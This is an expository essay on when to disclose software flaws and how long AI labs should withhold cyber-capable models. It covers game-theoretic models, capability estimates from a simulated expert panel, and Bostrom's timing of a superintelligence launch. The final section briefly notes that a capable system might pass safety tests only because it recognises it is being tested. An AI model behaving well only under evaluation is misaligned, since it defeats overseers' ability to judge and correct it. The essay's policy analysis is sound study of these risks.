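In the simple model defenders work at a fixed speed, but a deadline may make them work faster. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies this effect. In its model, a public body decides how long to keep a software flaw secret, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker typically releases it later than would be best for society, because hurrying costs the maker money while its customers suffer much of the harm from waiting.

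If the public body discloses a flaw immediately, attackers can read about it before anyone has a patch. If it sets no deadline, the maker has little reason to hurry, and the flaw stays open to anyone who finds it independently. The best deadline is somewhere in between, early enough to make the maker work faster than it would have chosen. In some cases, the maker then releases the patch on the day of the deadline.

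Arora, Telang and Xu extended the model so that fewer users install a poor patch. They found that a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch, though a maker might object that a rushed one will be bad. They also considered workarounds, such as switching off the affected part of a program. If some users can protect themselves this way, disclosure does less damage, so the public body can credibly set an earlier deadline. But total harm may still rise, because the earlier disclosure hurts users who can't use the workaround.

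*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a 2019 model by T. J. Canann, adds an attacker who has to decide whether searching for unknown flaws is worth the expense. When searching is expensive, an attacker who hears of no flaws may not attack at all, so secrecy protects people. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is cheap, because the attacker will then find something anyway. AI is making the search cheaper, which on this reasoning strengthens the case for publishing flaws.

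The software industry settled on giving makers about 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, before a security flaw is made public. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this practice works only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, makers patch it before attackers find it, and users can install the published patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. They think AI is weakening all three conditions, and that the important timing decision now belongs to the laboratory that releases the model.

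### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues model that decision as a game. A laboratory has a new AI model, while a defender and an attacker both have the previous one. The laboratory moves first and announces how many weeks it will keep the new model from the attacker. It can release the model to both sides at once, give it to the defender first, or keep it from both for all 48 weeks of the game.

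The defender and the attacker then race over a small number of software flaws. Each can attempt one step on one flaw every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch over nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which it can then use every week, though the exploit does less damage as more users install the patch. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the program, even if it hadn't already found the flaw.

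Whether an attempt succeeds depends on chance and on which AI model the player is using. Each side can see the other's progress, and the attacker cares only about doing as much damage as possible. Each side's best strategy is found by working backwards from the last week. The laboratory then picks the delay with the best result for the defender after subtracting the losses from holding the model back.

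Nobody has measured the weekly chance that an AI model will help someone complete one of these steps. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The panel read test results and developers' reports on five AI models and estimated the chances. The table gives its average estimates for three of the models. A step with a 25% chance each week takes four weeks on average. The last two rows add up these average waits for a single flaw, allowing the defender one week for shipping.

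| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |
| Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit | 39 | 12 | 7 |
| Average weeks until the defender ships a patch | 35 | 13 | 10 |

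When both sides have the same model, the attack frequency rises as that model improves, from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's overall result hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where each point is roughly the damage from one week of attacks on a completely unprotected flaw. Better models help the defender ship patches sooner, but they also help the attacker start sooner, and users don't install patches any faster.

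Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer series of steps, but their panel's estimates suggest a second cause. On average, the defender wins the race with GPT-4o but loses it with Mythos Preview, because the panel thought the chance of writing an exploit had risen more than sixfold while the chances of writing and testing a patch had only about tripled. Some of the increase in attacks therefore comes from the panel's belief that recent models have helped attackers more than defenders. If future models improved patching faster than exploitation, equal access might look much better.

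Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone makes the defender faster than the attacker again. The attacker, still using Opus 4.6, needs 12 weeks on average to write an exploit, and the defender ships a patch in 10. With two flaws, the best delay is 24 weeks, which improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with immediate public release and brings the attack frequency back down to 0.27. With one flaw, the best delay is 12 weeks.

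Under the stopping rule, the laboratory shouldn't wait longer than 24 weeks. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 for the whole game would improve the defender's result by 3.75, so the second 24 weeks would add only about 0.27. The assumed loss from waiting is 0.05 a week, or 1.2 over those 24 weeks.

### How far to trust the 168 days

To test the result, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of capabilities from the range of the panel's answers. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first was the best choice in 95% of these sets, compared with 80% to 87% for earlier models. But the five experts were the same language model in different roles, so they probably shared its mistakes, and the spread of their answers is a poor measure of how wrong they might all be. The draws also used the version with one flaw, in which the typical best delay was 12 weeks, so they don't show that 24 weeks is robust.

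The cost of delay is not based on data. Landolt and colleagues looked for the range of costs in which the choice of delay was not trivial, then picked a value from that range. Some delay was best at every cost they examined, but the best length depended on the cost. It would be much shorter for a laboratory losing a lot of revenue each week than for one losing little.

The number of flaws matters just as much, since going from one flaw to two doubled the best delay. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers, and the game doesn't show whether the best delay would keep growing, level off or become impractically long. The game also has a single defender who always gets the model, so it omits the harm to a hospital or a volunteer whom the laboratory leaves out.

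Users in the game also install patches too quickly. The game uses a published average of 63 days to fix a flaw as the time until everyone has installed the patch. If installation proceeds steadily and finishes on day 63, the average user installs on about day 32, twice as fast as the published average. Moody's found even longer medians of 87 and 107 days. With slower installation, users in the game would be exposed for longer, and the best delay would probably be longer too.

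Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion from rounds to calendar time is approximate, and say that the game identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration. Their finding that defenders benefit from a head start is much better supported than the figure of 168 days.

### Attackers who don't wait for the release

The game's most important omission is any way for the attacker to get the new model before the laboratory releases it. In terms of the stopping rule, the game gives the point where the monthly saving falls to the monthly cost but leaves out the possibility that the bought time runs out first.

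A 168-day period starting with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April ends on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had roughly similar hacking ability, on day 16. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model caught up after about five months, shortly before the period ended. UK AISI's general range for open-weight models is four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days), which puts 168 days in the middle, but AISI warned against applying that range to Mythos. These are all observed lags, and the time bought is shorter. A 12-week delay would have ended on 30 June, well before any open-weight model caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, before that date.

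A model by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lets attackers obtain an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, their own research or another company's release. Defenders with early access gain a head start only if they put their protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If the attacker takes *s* months on average, the defender takes *d* months and the laboratory withholds the model for *w* months, the chance of that is

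*s*/(*s* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−*w*(1/*s* + 1/*d*)))

The fraction is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if the laboratory never released the model. The rest of the formula lowers that chance to account for the release date. Commey assumes that defenders take 4.8 months on average, and the table combines that figure with three attacker speeds.

| Attacker's average time to a substitute | Chance of a head start, 168-day delay | Chance with an unlimited delay |
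|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (Commey's assumption) | 58% | 72% |
| 5 months (Lambert's estimate for open-weight models) | 46% | 51% |
| 16 days (the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5) | 10% | 10% |

Extending the delay achieves almost nothing against a fast attacker, while speeding up the defender helps far more. If defenders took 2.4 months instead of 4.8, their chance against the five-month attacker would rise from 46% to 65% with the same 168-day delay. These figures are for one representative defender and treat a lag as an average waiting time, which only roughly approximates how long a particular criminal group would take.

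Commey also proves that if a head start is the only benefit of a delay, and every delay has some drawback, the best delay shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster. It can be very long when attackers are slower. Under Commey's main assumptions, the best delay before a public release is 1.72 years, more than three times as long as Landolt's 168 days. The 1.72-year figure is close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

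The best policy depends just as much on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release of the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, defender-first release in 31%, and permanent restriction in 18%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, permanent restriction was best in 32% of cases, almost level with release with safeguards. Landolt's laboratory can't choose to release a model with safeguards, even though safeguards may deter casual attackers who don't know how to remove them.

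Estimating the value of a delay would require measuring how long particular attackers take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to go from access to working protection. Commey lists both among the quantities nobody has yet measured. Until someone does, a laboratory can at least decide in advance what would make it reconsider the delay. Commey suggests reopening the decision when another country's developer releases comparable weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, when users are seen removing safeguards, or when defenders fail to deliver the protection they promised. Such a failure could justify a longer delay if the defenders were short of time, or an immediate release if they had put off the work.

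### When the harm is a single catastrophe

The triangle adds up harm month by month, which suits fraud or ransomware. For an engineered pandemic, people care mainly about whether it happens at all. The same formula still works if *h* becomes the average number of successful attacks a month against an unprotected world. The area of the triangle is then the expected number of attacks, and the chance of at least one is

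1 − e^(−*h*(*D* − *T*)²/(2*D*))

The table keeps the nine months that defenders needed in the worked example.

| Rival arrives at month | Chance of catastrophe at one attack every 50 months | Chance at one attack a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 58.9% |

When attacks are rare, each month of delay still helps less than the one before, but when they are frequent, each month helps more. In the frequent case, delaying the rival from month 1 to month 2 lowers the risk by only 3.7 percentage points, because an attack will almost certainly come in the remaining time anyway, while going from month 4 to month 5 lowers it by 16.2. A developer that looked only at the first month might conclude that waiting was useless, so it needs to compare whole delays of different lengths.

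When the possible loss is very large, the harm from each month of withholding hardly matters, and the developer should usually withhold until it can gain no more time. If the catastrophe counts as 1,000 units of harm, lowering its chance from 6.9% to 1.8% prevents 51 units of expected harm, while withholding for four months causes only 8. But the decision depends on a small probability that nobody can estimate well. If the true chance of an attack were a tenth as high, the same delay would prevent about 5 units and wouldn't be worth it.

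A developer can end a delay at any time but can't recall weights once people have copied them, so it has an extra reason to wait when it expects important information soon. Suppose a test next month will show whether an existing vaccine works against a newly described virus. Waiting for the result could be worthwhile even if an average month of delay did more harm than good, because the developer could avoid an irreversible mistake if the vaccine turned out not to work.

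### When the gain is safety research

Coverage has no obvious equivalent when researchers use a delay to make the AI system itself safer. The danger may come from launching the system, and it falls as researchers learn more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long to wait before launching an AI far more capable than people, if a failed launch would kill everyone and a successful one would cure disease and ageing. He counts only people alive today. Waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but more of these people die of ordinary causes before it happens.

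He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without such an AI, and about 1,400 if it keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *g* the rate at which research lowers the risk of failure. To maximise average lifespan, people should wait until that risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*)

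At that point, waiting a little longer loses as much expected life as it gains, which is the break-even half of the stopping rule. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research lowers it by 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, above the starting risk, and people should launch immediately because waiting achieves too little. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait about nine years. If it halves every year, they should wait about four years, and if it halves every month, about seven months. Bostrom also finds that very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch, and that intermediate rates favour the longest waits.

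How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on whose lives count. Someone who values future generations as well as people alive today would accept a far longer wait for a small reduction in risk, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom leaves that calculation for later work. Among people alive today, the old and ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

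Research probably won't lower the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He expects fairly fast progress for about a year after that, then much slower progress. Under those assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years and comes after the system is built. This matches the AI2040 plan to use a company's lead late.

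In Bostrom's model, researchers can also test the system as they go. They start out considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to the true risk. A single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%, before counting any improvement in the system itself. It would make little sense to keep the same launch date whichever result came back. Bostrom finds that a rule for responding to test results does better than a fixed date, provided that the people in charge are willing to follow it. Real tests may be less reliable than these, since a capable system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

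Bostrom's calculation doesn't include a competitor who might launch first. A company that waits alone can't gain more time than its lead, even if the formula gives nine years as the best delay. Amodei estimates that an American company usually leads the others by a few months at most. That might cover the burst of progress Bostrom expects at the start, but most of the following year of research would require an agreement with the other companies or a government that could make them wait.
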